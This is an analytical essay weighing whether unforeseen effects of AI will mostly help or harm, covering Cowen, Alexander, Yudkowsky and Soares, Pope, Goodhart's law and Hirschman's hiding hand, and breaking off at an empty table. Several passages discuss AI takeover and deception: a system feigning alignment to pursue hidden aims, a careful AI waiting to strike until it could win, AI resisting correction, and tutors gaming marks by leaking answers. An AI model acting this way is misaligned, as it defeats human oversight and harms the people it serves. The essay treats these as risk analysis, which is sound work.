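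The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. As Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report, the judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and he credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in it. (Mogensen was the third.)

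Elliott Thornley shows that even a person with imprecise credences can rule some options out. Suppose that, of three AI safety programmes, A prevents 10 accidents if future systems hide their intentions from developers and none otherwise, B prevents 10 if they don't hide them and none if they do, and C prevents 4 either way. If your credence that the systems will hide their intentions ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, A and B each have an expected value anywhere from 2 to 8, so neither beats C throughout the range. But if you toss a coin to choose between A and B, you can expect to prevent 5 accidents at every probability in the range. The coin toss is therefore better than C, and you can rule C out.

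Clifton liked the argument but doubted that it gives much guidance. Once you reject C, you know only that A is best at some probability in your range, and it may be terrible at another. He suggested that continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company could be best on one view of the future, while leaving to campaign for a pause could be best on another. He also questioned whether people can in practice identify which options to reject, and whether they must prefer the coin toss.

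Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the maximality rule because a clear preference becomes no preference if even one probability at the edge of the range reverses it. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths, so a score above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap. The licensing scheme with no known benefit has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 3, so it scores 1/3 against an alternative worth exactly zero. Adding a known benefit of 1 raises the score to 2/3.

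This seems closer to how people weigh uncertain choices, but the verdict depends heavily on the edges of the range. If the government's lowest credence were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the range with no known benefit would run from −5 to +4. Its midpoint would be −0.5, so the scheme would look slightly bad. Clifton's main worry was that nobody can say where the edges are.

An entrant writing as Impartial Partially proposes considering how an action affects each person, and setting aside anyone for whom the effect is impossible to judge. Under this approach, if one person has a clear complaint against the action and nobody has a clear complaint against the alternative, the alternative is the better choice. DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive in principle but doubts that it would help much in practice, because even a donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad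 for others.

The third premise may be the weakest, because it covers every real choice. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) imagines a train whose stops are decisions, each a little harder to judge than the one before. At the first, you can press a button that is certain to kill everyone. At the next, you can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to do so. Whether you should is slightly less clear, since the attempt might fail and leave people better prepared. Much further along, you can try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which might make it more willing to retaliate or distract it from AI. Most passengers would stay on past the first stop, so judgment must become arbitrary somewhere later. Buhler asks why that has to happen before the first decision that anyone actually faces. DiGiovanni answers that a judgment becomes arbitrary once it depends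 on how a person fills in the missing details, but people will also disagree about when that happens.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that people often have the relevant facts but have not had time to work out what follows from them. On that model, they can estimate how much they are still missing and keep thinking until the estimate is small. Thinking longer would help with a policy whose side effects a careful analyst could find in a month, but less with a technology that nobody has invented yet.

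### Whether known effects should decide

Almost everyone thinks you should save a drowning child if you can, even though nobody knows what her descendants will do. The philosopher Richard Chappell explains this in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) using Lenman's distinction between visible and invisible consequences. If we have no idea what the invisible consequences are, they give us no reason to act either way. The child's life is a reason to save her, and no other reason opposes it. Better information might reveal stronger reasons not to save her, but that possibility doesn't weaken the known reason unless we have grounds to expect it.

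A commenter objected that Chappell must either be assuming that the unknown effects sum to zero, which is the symmetry argument again, or be choosing to leave them out, which needs its own defence. Chappell answers that a reason must favour one option over another, and cluelessness favours neither. This answer works well for the drowning child. He concedes that it is less simple when people can see considerations on both sides but don't know how to weigh them, and he thinks they then have to make a judgment call. The AI pause is plainly one of these cases.

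Chappell also proposes a principle he calls *Value Correlation*, that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to turn out well in the long run. He points out that hardly anyone thinks a nuclear war is as likely to turn out well in the long run as badly. The commenter imagined someone who does think so, because the survivors might build a more peaceful world, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's guess over that person's. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle this, and that people have to judge for themselves which claim is more credible.

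If Value Correlation is true, the unforeseeable effects of an AI policy don't cancel out, but tend to be good or bad in line with the foreseeable ones. Someone who expects the foreseeable effects to be mostly good should then expect mostly good surprises, and the same holds for harm. The principle doesn't establish whether the foreseeable effects will be good or bad. Chappell offers it as common sense and a starting point, and it is more plausible for saving a life than for a technology whose visible effects are already mixed.

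### Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen also starts from the premise that nobody can foresee AI's effects, but he ends up in favour of AI. He makes this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he posted on his blog *Marginal Revolution* on 27 March 2023 and The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023).

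Cowen says most living Americans have known only a sheltered period, with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology, and that AI will end this period. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, and he thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He sees human extinction as one distant possibility among many, and is not impressed when someone shows that it is as likely as the others.

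He then explains why careful people still talk themselves into fear. Destroying is easier than creating, so people can imagine a catastrophe in one step, while a good future requires thousands of things to fit together in ways nobody can describe in advance. So the longer a person reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic she becomes.

Cowen's argument, like DiGiovanni's, is about biased lists, but Cowen is confident about the direction of the bias. Suppose AI could go well in ten ways and badly in ten, all equally likely and equally important, and a forecaster thinks of eight of the bad ones and two of the good. Eight of the ten possibilities she has missed are good, so most of her surprises will be good. If Cowen is right about the bias, the unknowns have a predictable direction, and his argument supports a stronger conclusion than radical agnosticism.

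But Cowen's explanation can also support the pessimists. If destruction is easier than creation, it will be easier for forecasters to describe, but it may also be more likely to happen. For example, people can think of more ways to break a window than to make one, and breaking one is in fact easier. To show that fear of AI comes from a bias, Cowen needs evidence that people overestimate the risk of catastrophe even after allowing for how much easier destruction is. He offers little beyond the record of earlier technologies.

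Cowen also has reasons for going ahead besides ignorance. He thinks the sheltered period is ending anyway, so a country that holds AI back will still face radical uncertainty and may get nothing in return. He also thinks more intelligence could help with other dangers, and he would prefer the United States to lead rather than China. In the licensing example, his claim is that we know as little about *U*(B) as about *U*(A), so nobody may treat inaction as the safe option. This is a good objection to counting only the unknown consequences of building AI, but it doesn't show that the two sets of unknown consequences are equally bad. A government can also choose how fast to go even if it can't choose to stand still. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

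### The alien starship

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, so he thought survival more likely than not. But he argued that uncertainty can't be the reason to expect survival. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions.

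In one version of the argument, very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should stick with that low base rate. Alexander replies that if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, we would worry despite knowing almost nothing about it. There is no base rate for such ships, and he thinks the same is true of AI systems more capable than people. Any estimate depends on which past cases we choose. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has emerged from an older one, and Alexander says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. (His second figure is rough, since a species can also vanish by gradually turning into its successor.) He doesn't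 claim that either estimate is correct. People would have to argue about which set of cases AI belongs to, and Cowen assumes in his essay that it belongs with inventions, without defending the comparison.

Another version of the argument relies on counting scenarios. The aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, and if someone lists a hundred such possibilities and only one is that they kill us, the risk seems to be 1 percent. But she could halve that figure just by listing a hundred more harmless possibilities. This is the same weakness in the principle of indifference, and it is a serious problem for Cowen's remark that every scenario is distant. Each specific way that AI might kill everyone may well be very unlikely, but the question is how likely they are as a group. If there are fifty separate ways, each with a 0.5 percent chance, and no two can both happen, the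 total is 25 percent. The chances of the many ways that things could go well add up in the same way.

In the last version of the argument that Alexander describes, people treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. He compares this to the early days of Covid, when he says doctors found no study of whether the new virus spread between people and dismissed the worry for that reason. A missing study is evidence only if someone would probably have done it and published the result.

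This is enough to refute the inference from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine", but it doesn't support Alexander's 33 percent, which he attributes to a lot of thought about the question. His rule for total ignorance is also unsafe. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a credence of 50 percent, and that anyone who prefers another number must make a specific case. But the statements that AI will mostly help people, that it will mostly harm them, and that it will make little difference can't all have a credence of 50 percent, because at most one of them is true. Alexander also hardly addresses Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible, which doesn't depend on the fallacy.

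Cowen later put more weight on the burden of proof. In the May 2023 EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, quoted on Stanford's Book Haven blog, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". A society may reasonably demand strong evidence before it restricts a technology, but that is a rule about when to act. A forecaster who has seen no proof of danger still has to estimate how likely it is.

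## The case that surprises will mostly be bad

When the hosts of *Bankless* asked Yudkowsky what a good outcome would look like, he said it would look like him being wrong. He didn't think anyone would reach one by accident. If programmers who doubt that computer security is hard write a new operating system, he said, the chance that it will be secure is effectively zero. He also compared the problem to building a rocket for the first time, when mistakes rarely make the rocket fly better.

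It is hard to dispute that surprises are mostly bad for builders. A rocket flies only if its engines, tanks, valves and guidance all work, so a fuel tank that is stronger than expected can't make up for a failed pump. Suppose a design relies on 100 independent assumptions, each 99 percent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The engineers are probably wrong about at least one assumption, and although they don't know which, they can be fairly sure the error will harm the design.

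Pope saw Yudkowsky as a critic of the project, so he took Yudkowsky's mistakes as good news, but he allowed one exception. Someone might think, on general grounds, that humanity's chance of surviving AI is one in a million, then find specific evidence that raises it to one in ten thousand. If that evidence proved faulty, that person should become more pessimistic. Pope saw no sign that Yudkowsky had reasoned this way, since most of Yudkowsky's specific arguments are reasons to expect danger.

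How much more hopeful a pessimist should become after finding a mistake in his reasoning depends on how his arguments fit together. If he has five independent reasons to expect catastrophe, each giving a 30 percent chance, the total is 83 percent, and losing one reason lowers it only to 76. But if he expects catastrophe because he has ruled out five ways of avoiding it, any one of which would be enough to save everyone, a mistake about just one of them could invalidate his whole case.

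Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the analogy was poor even as a description of engineering. Someone asked whether a spacecraft can return from orbit will notice that the heat of re-entry could destroy it, but she may not think of inventing a new kind of heat-resistant tile. Her forecast will then be too pessimistic, which Byrnes considered a normal mistake. Another commenter answered that people rarely solve a technical problem without noticing. Edison had to search hard for a light bulb filament, and it took decades for anyone to arrive at tungsten. Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky had been discussing whether people are likely to solve alignment at all. A forecaster answering that question has to allow for solutions that other people will find on purpose.

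The commenter then restated Yudkowsky's reasoning more carefully. For Yudkowsky to be right, the problem only has to be harder than people think, which is usual for new projects, whereas for him to be wrong, it has to be easier, which is unusual. But this argument depends on whose estimate is meant. Builders often underestimate how hard their own project is, while outsiders often overestimate it, and Yudkowsky is an outsider.

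The analogy shows only that the effect of an error depends on where it lies. Errors usually hurt a plan that has to work, but they also usually weaken an argument for doom. AI companies have plans, so the surprises in their safety work will probably be unwelcome to them. That gives Yudkowsky no reason to expect things to go worse than he already predicts, and expecting this would violate conservation of expected evidence.

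### Positive model violations

Before the podcast, in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism published in 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He called a mistake in a hopeful direction a "positive model violation", or miracle. He gave one possible example, though he wasn't hopeful about it. Nobody else had written such a list, which he took as a sign of how few researchers understood the dangers. Perhaps some of them did understand but couldn't write clearly, in which case the field was stronger than it looked.

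A reader of an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky pointed out that a violation of someone's model differs from a merely unlikely event. If you buy a lottery ticket and win a million dollars, the win is unlikely but consistent with your understanding of lotteries. Winning without a ticket would mean you had misunderstood how they work. Similarly, it would be unexpected but easy to explain if many AI researchers switched to safety work. If advanced AI systems naturally accepted correction, that would violate Yudkowsky's model, because he thinks they will resist it.

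The same reader argued that violations should be fairly common with AI. People understand lotteries well enough to dismiss the chance of winning without a ticket. Their models of AI, politics and human nature are much weaker, so they should expect some violations, both positive and negative.

For an extreme pessimist, though, positive violations matter more than negative ones. If he is already 99 percent sure that everyone will die, a negative violation can hardly make the outcome worse. It might bring the date forward or change the cause of death. He could therefore be right that most of his mistakes are not hopeful, even though nearly all the mistakes that change the outcome are good ones.

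### Having only one attempt

Yudkowsky told *Bankless* that people could solve alignment if they had 50 years and unlimited retries. He thinks researchers in new fields start out too optimistic and learn from failure. In 1955 the founders of AI research proposed to make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in one summer with ten researchers, and the work took about 70 years. (Pope answers that machine learning has often worked better than experts predicted.) Yudkowsky thinks people won't get to learn from failure this way with AI, because a failure on the first really dangerous attempt will kill everyone.

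Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, developed this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book's thesis is that creating superintelligent AI (AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task) in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. *A Cursed Problem*, the online supplement to the book's tenth chapter, traces the difficulty of alignment to basic features of the problem. The book compares these features with those of other kinds of engineering that have gone badly wrong, such as space probes, which nobody can go and repair after launch, and nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators can respond.

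A nuclear reactor is an example of a system in which errors tend to make the outcome worse. Its power stays level when the neutrons from each generation of splitting atoms split exactly as many atoms in the next. If they split slightly fewer, the reaction fades and stops. If they split slightly more, the power rises, but slowly, because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive seconds late and the reaction needs them to grow. Once the excess is larger than 0.65 percent, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second. An operator who aims for level power and misses by 1 percent will get either a shutdown or an accident, both of which are worse than level power.

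Yudkowsky and Soares think the hardest part of alignment is the gap between what they call Before, when an AI system couldn't kill everyone if it tried, and After, when it could. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, so the climbers get only good surprises until one of them reaches the rung that kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

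However, a collection of disasters doesn't show how often errors lead to disaster. The first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, for example, although nobody could have rescued the crew. But NASA had rehearsed two months earlier, when the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

The dispute over rehearsal sharpened in April 2023, when SpaceX launched its full Starship rocket for the first time and it blew up before reaching orbit. Yudkowsky presented this as a sign that people can't get problems this hard right on the first try. Many readers replied that SpaceX hadn't been trying to. The rocket had no crew, so launching early and learning from the explosion was cheaper than years of extra checks. One critic accepted the comparison with AI and asked how much first-time success would cost. Developers could manage an extra 10 percent,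 but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem because their competitors wouldn't want to pay it. Another commenter feared that cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent might take ten times the budget and time.

The critic's main complaint was that Yudkowsky confuses having no second chance with having no chance to experiment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, has made the same complaint. A commenter quotes him under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which defends the one-attempt argument. Christiano agrees that some attempt will be critical, but he expects researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error before then.

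Commenters on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* disagree about whether those lessons would still hold once an AI system could take over. One, defending the book, argues that developers will have to carry their methods across that gap even if AI improves smoothly. A sceptic grants that a world in which mistakes kill you differs from one in which they don't, but says the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The sceptic is right that a difference between two situations doesn't show that a method will fail in the second. The defender can reply that, unlike a machine moved to Australia, an AI system has a reason to behave differently once it can take over.

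The disagreement over whether tests resemble real use matters for the direction of surprises as well as the size of the damage. If tests do resemble it, developers will find most of the harmful errors while they are easy to fix, and the remaining surprises could go either way. Otherwise, the errors will stay in the plan until it has to work.

### Why good arrangements may be rare

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what technique will produce it or how it would kill people. Steven Adler explains in his review of the book that they regard these as "hard calls", because small changes in the world could completely change the answer. An "easy call" concerns the end result, which may be predictable even when the route isn't. The opening part of the online supplement, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, is named after this distinction. On the podcast, Yudkowsky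 gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which he can predict would beat him even though he can't predict its moves. If human extinction is an easy call, it could be predictable even if many of the events leading to it are surprises.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence that it is more than 98 percent likely. It reconstructs the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as starting from the claim that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they are much more powerful. That claim alone doesn't imply that the results will be bad. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need to add that people would want only a few of the possible results.

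A good reason to expect mostly bad surprises is that few of the possible outcomes are good for people. If you connected the parts of a working car in some other way, it would almost certainly not drive. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of arranging the matter on Earth would provide none of these. Yudkowsky similarly pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humanity in one tiny part of it. The sphere also contains minds kinder than any person, but he thinks nobody knows how to find them. A superintelligence would prefer some arrangement of the world's atoms, and he sees no reason why that arrangement should include people and their farms.

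The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* supports part of this case. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the basic form of the thesis roughly correct but criticises the case for inevitable doom based on it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and we also need to know which ones developers are likely to make. Almost all possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but the pages in a library almost always make sense because people wrote them. Anyone who treats all possible minds as equally likely relies on the principle of indifference and faces the same problem of how to divide up the possibilities. Pope thinks that real AI systems will also occupy a small corner of the sphere, fairly near ours, because developers train them on human writing.

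Biologists have a precise version of the few-good-states argument. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Ronald Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait, and the ideal organism as another point at a distance *d*. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the ideal.

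Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the direction of the ideal. By the cosine rule, the new squared distance is

*d*² − 2*dr* cos θ + *r*².

This is smaller than *d*² when cos θ is greater than *r*/2*d*. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any chosen one, and cos θ roughly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. So the chance that the mutation helps is about

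1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Traits (*n*) | Distance from the ideal (*d*) | Size of the change (*r*) | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 42% |

A small random change is almost as likely to help as to hurt, while a large one to a complicated and well-adapted organism nearly always hurts. The odds are better in the last row, because an organism far from the ideal has much more room to improve. Even there, mutations do harm on average if we measure harm by the squared distance from the ideal. The average of cos θ is zero, so the average new squared distance is *d*² + *r*², which is always more than *d*².

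This is only an illustration when applied to AI. Nobody can count society's traits or measure how far it is from an ideal, and people disagree about what the ideal would be. Most importantly, the changes AI brings are not random, because developers and customers choose them expecting some benefit and drop many that disappoint.

Being able to undo bad changes makes a large difference, even when the changes are random. In the second row, a change has about a 2.3 percent chance of helping. Someone who has to keep the first change she tries will almost certainly be worse off, but if she can undo each failure and try again from the same starting point, she has a 90 percent chance of finding an improvement within 100 tries. Natural selection also discards failures, and it has produced eyes and wings from mutations that were mostly harmful. The few-good-states argument therefore supports a gloomy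 forecast only if people can't reverse the bad changes, or if the process that chooses the changes selects for the wrong thing.

### What happens when a goal leaves something out

A system can aim at the wrong thing because its developers forgot to mention part of what they wanted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The system receives a goal that mentions only some of them and keeps changing the world, step by step, to do better on that goal. In one example, the system recommends content, and the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

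As the system improves its score, it takes resources from the attributes its goal leaves out, because it can use those resources to raise its score further. If this continues to the end, those attributes fall to their lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the exact conditions under which this makes people arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the goal leaves out. Roughly, losing a neglected attribute has to harm people so much that no gain in the others can make up for it.

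An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Four attributes share 4 units of resources, and the system's goal includes only revenue. The table gives two measures of people's welfare, the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts and the sum of their square roots.

| Units for revenue | Units for each of the other three | Welfare (logarithms) | Welfare (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|
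| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 3.7 |
| 3.7 | 0.1 | −5.6 | 2.9 |
| 3.97 | 0.01 | −12.4 | 2.3 |

On both measures, the system first makes people better off, because revenue was too low, then passes the best point and makes them worse off. With logarithms, welfare falls without limit as the neglected attributes approach zero, while with square roots it never falls below 2. If each unit were worth the same wherever it went, welfare wouldn't change at all.

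This is a reason to expect bad surprises in particular, because the early results are encouraging. A company that saw only the first two rows would conclude that the goal was good and let the system continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the bad outcome. The system can keep the unmentioned attributes at their current levels, though someone has to be able to identify them. Or people can keep revising the goal as they see its effects, which works only while they are still able to change it.

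Yudkowsky also worries that even if developers specified a complete goal, the system might not adopt it. One of his examples is natural selection, which favoured only the spread of an organism's genes but produced people who enjoy sex and use condoms. Another is ice cream, which our ancestors never ate but which appeals to tastes that evolved for foods such as honey and fatty meat. Pope replies that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for caring about it. AI systems do learn about human values during training, and developers can penalise behaviour that departs from them.

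The ice cream example later led to a smaller dispute like the one about the rocket. A commenter pointed out that honey poured over animal fat has far more sugar and fat than ice cream, and that both ingredients were available in the past. If people just wanted as much sugar and fat as possible, they would eat that. A defender of the example conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful, since people's tastes had turned out even harder to predict than he had supposed. That is a fair response to this correction, but someone who responds to every correction this way is treating all errors in his argument as support for it, and should have been more confident from the start.

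### When pursuing a proxy does harm

Developers rarely write down what they want directly. They use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a user's rating. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Researchers have recently tried to determine when this failure is harmless.

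Let *G* be the true value of an option and *M* its proxy score, so that *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the error. If *G* and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, then the expected true value of an option with score *m* is

*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(ξ)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of the score is real. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. The developer will be disappointed, as with the optimizer's curse, but she does better the harder she searches.

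The result is different if the error has a *heavier tail* than the true value, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. Suppose a school tries out AI tutors and keeps the one whose pupils get the highest marks. Most of the tutors teach, but one in a thousand leaks the answers, and its pupils beat everyone else's. If the school tries 10 tutors, the chance that it includes one that leaks answers is 1 percent. With 1,000 tutors the chance is 63 percent. With 10,000 it is more than 99.99 percent, so the school will almost certainly keep a tutor that leaks answers, even though marks were a good guide when it tried only 10.

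*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the possible outcomes without assuming that the errors are independent of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome worsens as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. The table gives the definitions in words, and its last row follows *Take Goodhart Seriously*.

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal, among the highest scores | Expected value of the goal as the score rises |
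|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls towards zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Falls towards zero | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Becomes negative | Falls |

In the strong case, more optimisation does harm, and the expected value of the goal can fall without limit. A heavy tail is usually not enough by itself to cause this. If the school's cheating tutors were otherwise no different from the rest, a very large search would leave it with a roughly average tutor. It would end up with a worse than average tutor only if the highest marks went with bad teaching, for example because tutors that leak answers also put their pupils off studying.

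Sienicki and Sienicki's bound rules out the worst of these outcomes, but only if the error is small for every option. Developers of advanced AI have few examples of the extreme options, which are where the tails differ, so they may not know which row of the table applies to them until they have searched too far. In most rows, a developer who uses the score as her forecast will be disappointed. The last row is the only one in which searching further leaves people worse off than stopping earlier.

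## The case that surprises will mostly be good

The optimistic case rests mainly on how people respond to problems. A forecaster can predict many problems today from known weaknesses, but a solution may depend on something nobody has invented yet, like the heat-resistant tile in Byrnes's example. Developers try many methods and keep the ones that work. Once a product is on sale, customers, courts and governments keep changing how people use it. A forecast that leaves out these later responses will be too gloomy.

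Suppose a hospital tries an AI tool that is equally likely to save or lose it £10,000 a month. If it has to keep the tool for a year, it breaks even on average. If it can drop a bad tool after one month, it gains £120,000 in the good case and loses £10,000 in the bad one, an average gain of £55,000. The option to drop a bad tool makes the hospital's average result positive, even though the tools themselves are no better.

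This works only if the hospital notices the loss, bears it itself and can still stop using the tool. If one tool in a hundred does £10 million of damage in its first month, the average gain of £55,000 becomes an average loss of about £46,000.

A forecaster who already expects people to respond well can't also expect good surprises. So the optimist has to claim that published forecasts give these responses too little weight. One reason they might is that, as Cowen remarked, people can imagine a catastrophe in one step.

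Some optimists extend the argument to an AI system that turns against people. They argue that its first attempt would also have to succeed, because a failed attack would alarm governments into acting, and even brilliant people seldom succeed at anything difficult the first time. This is a fair point about a reckless system, but a careful one might wait until it was likely to win, and people would then get no warning to respond to.

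### Machine learning that worked better than predicted

Machine learning has produced several good surprises, at least for the people building it. Statisticians long distrusted models with too many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A curve with ten parameters can fit ten data points exactly, including their errors, and may swing wildly between them. By the same reasoning, a network with far more parameters than training examples should memorise the examples and do badly on new ones.

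In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned nearly all of the labels, which is possible only by memorising. When the labels were correct, the same kinds of network did well on new pictures, so they had learned something general even though they could have memorised the training pictures. Classical theory had no good explanation for this.

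Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are a smaller example. One network produces fake images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Yudkowsky doubted that such an odd arrangement had worked straight away, but it had. Pope takes this mistake, along with Yudkowsky's low expectations of neural networks in general, as evidence that Yudkowsky also overestimates the difficulty of alignment. (Researchers later found these networks notoriously unstable to train, so an easy start didn't mean that the method was reliable.)

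Pope's inference depends on whether alignment resembles the rest of machine learning, and he thinks it does. Researchers have tried many training methods that sound alarming, but most have failed to beat the usual ones, and he expects current alignment techniques to work with those that succeed. One method on his list, Constitutional AI, is itself an alignment technique, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Critics reply that his evidence mostly concerns capability, and that developers learn very little about a model's aims from seeing that it still works after they double its size.

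If Pope is right that Yudkowsky is mistaken about neural networks, alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, but there may also be less time to solve it.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

Language models rarely misread instructions in the way early writers on AI risk often imagined. Those writers described a machine that took its instructions so literally that, if asked to get rid of cancer, it might kill everyone who could develop it. Someone who asks a language model about cancer gets an answer about screening and treatment, and the model can explain why killing the patients wouldn't count as a cure. Optimists see this as very good news, since nobody had to write down a full definition of what people value.

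Pessimists answer that a system can understand a value without acting on it, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. They also think that training corrects beliefs more reliably than aims. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so almost any hard task helps to correct its reasoning. But a system with the wrong aims can be excellent at chemistry. Suppose it wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its developers is the best way to get the chance. It will score as well in training as a system that cares about the developers.

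Optimists reply that developers choose what training rewards. If half the training examples concern treating people well, a system that gets them wrong is penalised just as it would be for getting chemistry wrong. Developers can also correct subtler mistakes as the system improves. Once it has learned not to lie, for example, they can penalise it for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding. Pessimists respond that developers can correct only the mistakes they see. They argue that no set of examples covers every situation in which a very capable system will act, and that developers could not penalise a system once it had taken over.

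How much the good news should lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk depends on what she feared. Suppose she gave a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by a system that misunderstands people, and 20 percent to one caused by a system that understands them but doesn't care. If she now rules out misunderstanding, her total should fall from 30 percent to about 22 percent (20/90). A forecaster who never worried about misunderstanding has little reason to change his estimate.

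### Hirschman's hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1967) argued that unforeseen trouble tends to prompt unforeseen creativity. His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill, in what is now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 and relied on local bamboo for about 85 percent of its raw material. The bamboo flowers once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. This happened soon after 1959, and the dead plants fell apart on their way down the river. New shoots would take years to grow.

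The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then organised people to collect bamboo from villages across the region, cut other timber, and started testing faster-growing plants. The planners had overestimated the bamboo supply, but they had also failed to foresee these alternatives.

Hirschman thought that such errors offset each other for a reason. People can't count on their own creativity, because it always comes as a surprise, so if they saw every difficulty in advance, they would turn down tasks they could manage. They attempt these tasks only because they also underestimate the difficulties, as if a "hiding hand" had covered them up.

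He didn't claim that this always ends well. For it to do so, he said, the difficulties have to appear late, after people have committed so much money and prestige that they will fight to save the project. He compared two colonial schemes in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble in their early years. Officials abandoned a groundnut scheme after a few years, while those running the Owen Falls power station built power lines to new customers in Kenya and Uganda. He accepted that the station might still have been a poor investment.

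This condition fits badly with the other part of the optimists' case. The hospital did well because it could drop a bad tool after a month, whereas the hiding hand works best on people who can't leave. A company that has staked its future on an AI system may work very hard to fix it, but may also keep running it when it ought to shut it down.

### The test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) assembled data on 2,062 projects, including dams, roads and railways, from 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They compared actual costs with the forecast from when the decision to build was made. They usually measured benefits by use in the first year, such as traffic or electricity generated, and compared this with the forecast too. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically exceed their forecast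 by more than costs exceed theirs.

| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefit ÷ forecast | Share in which the benefit ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
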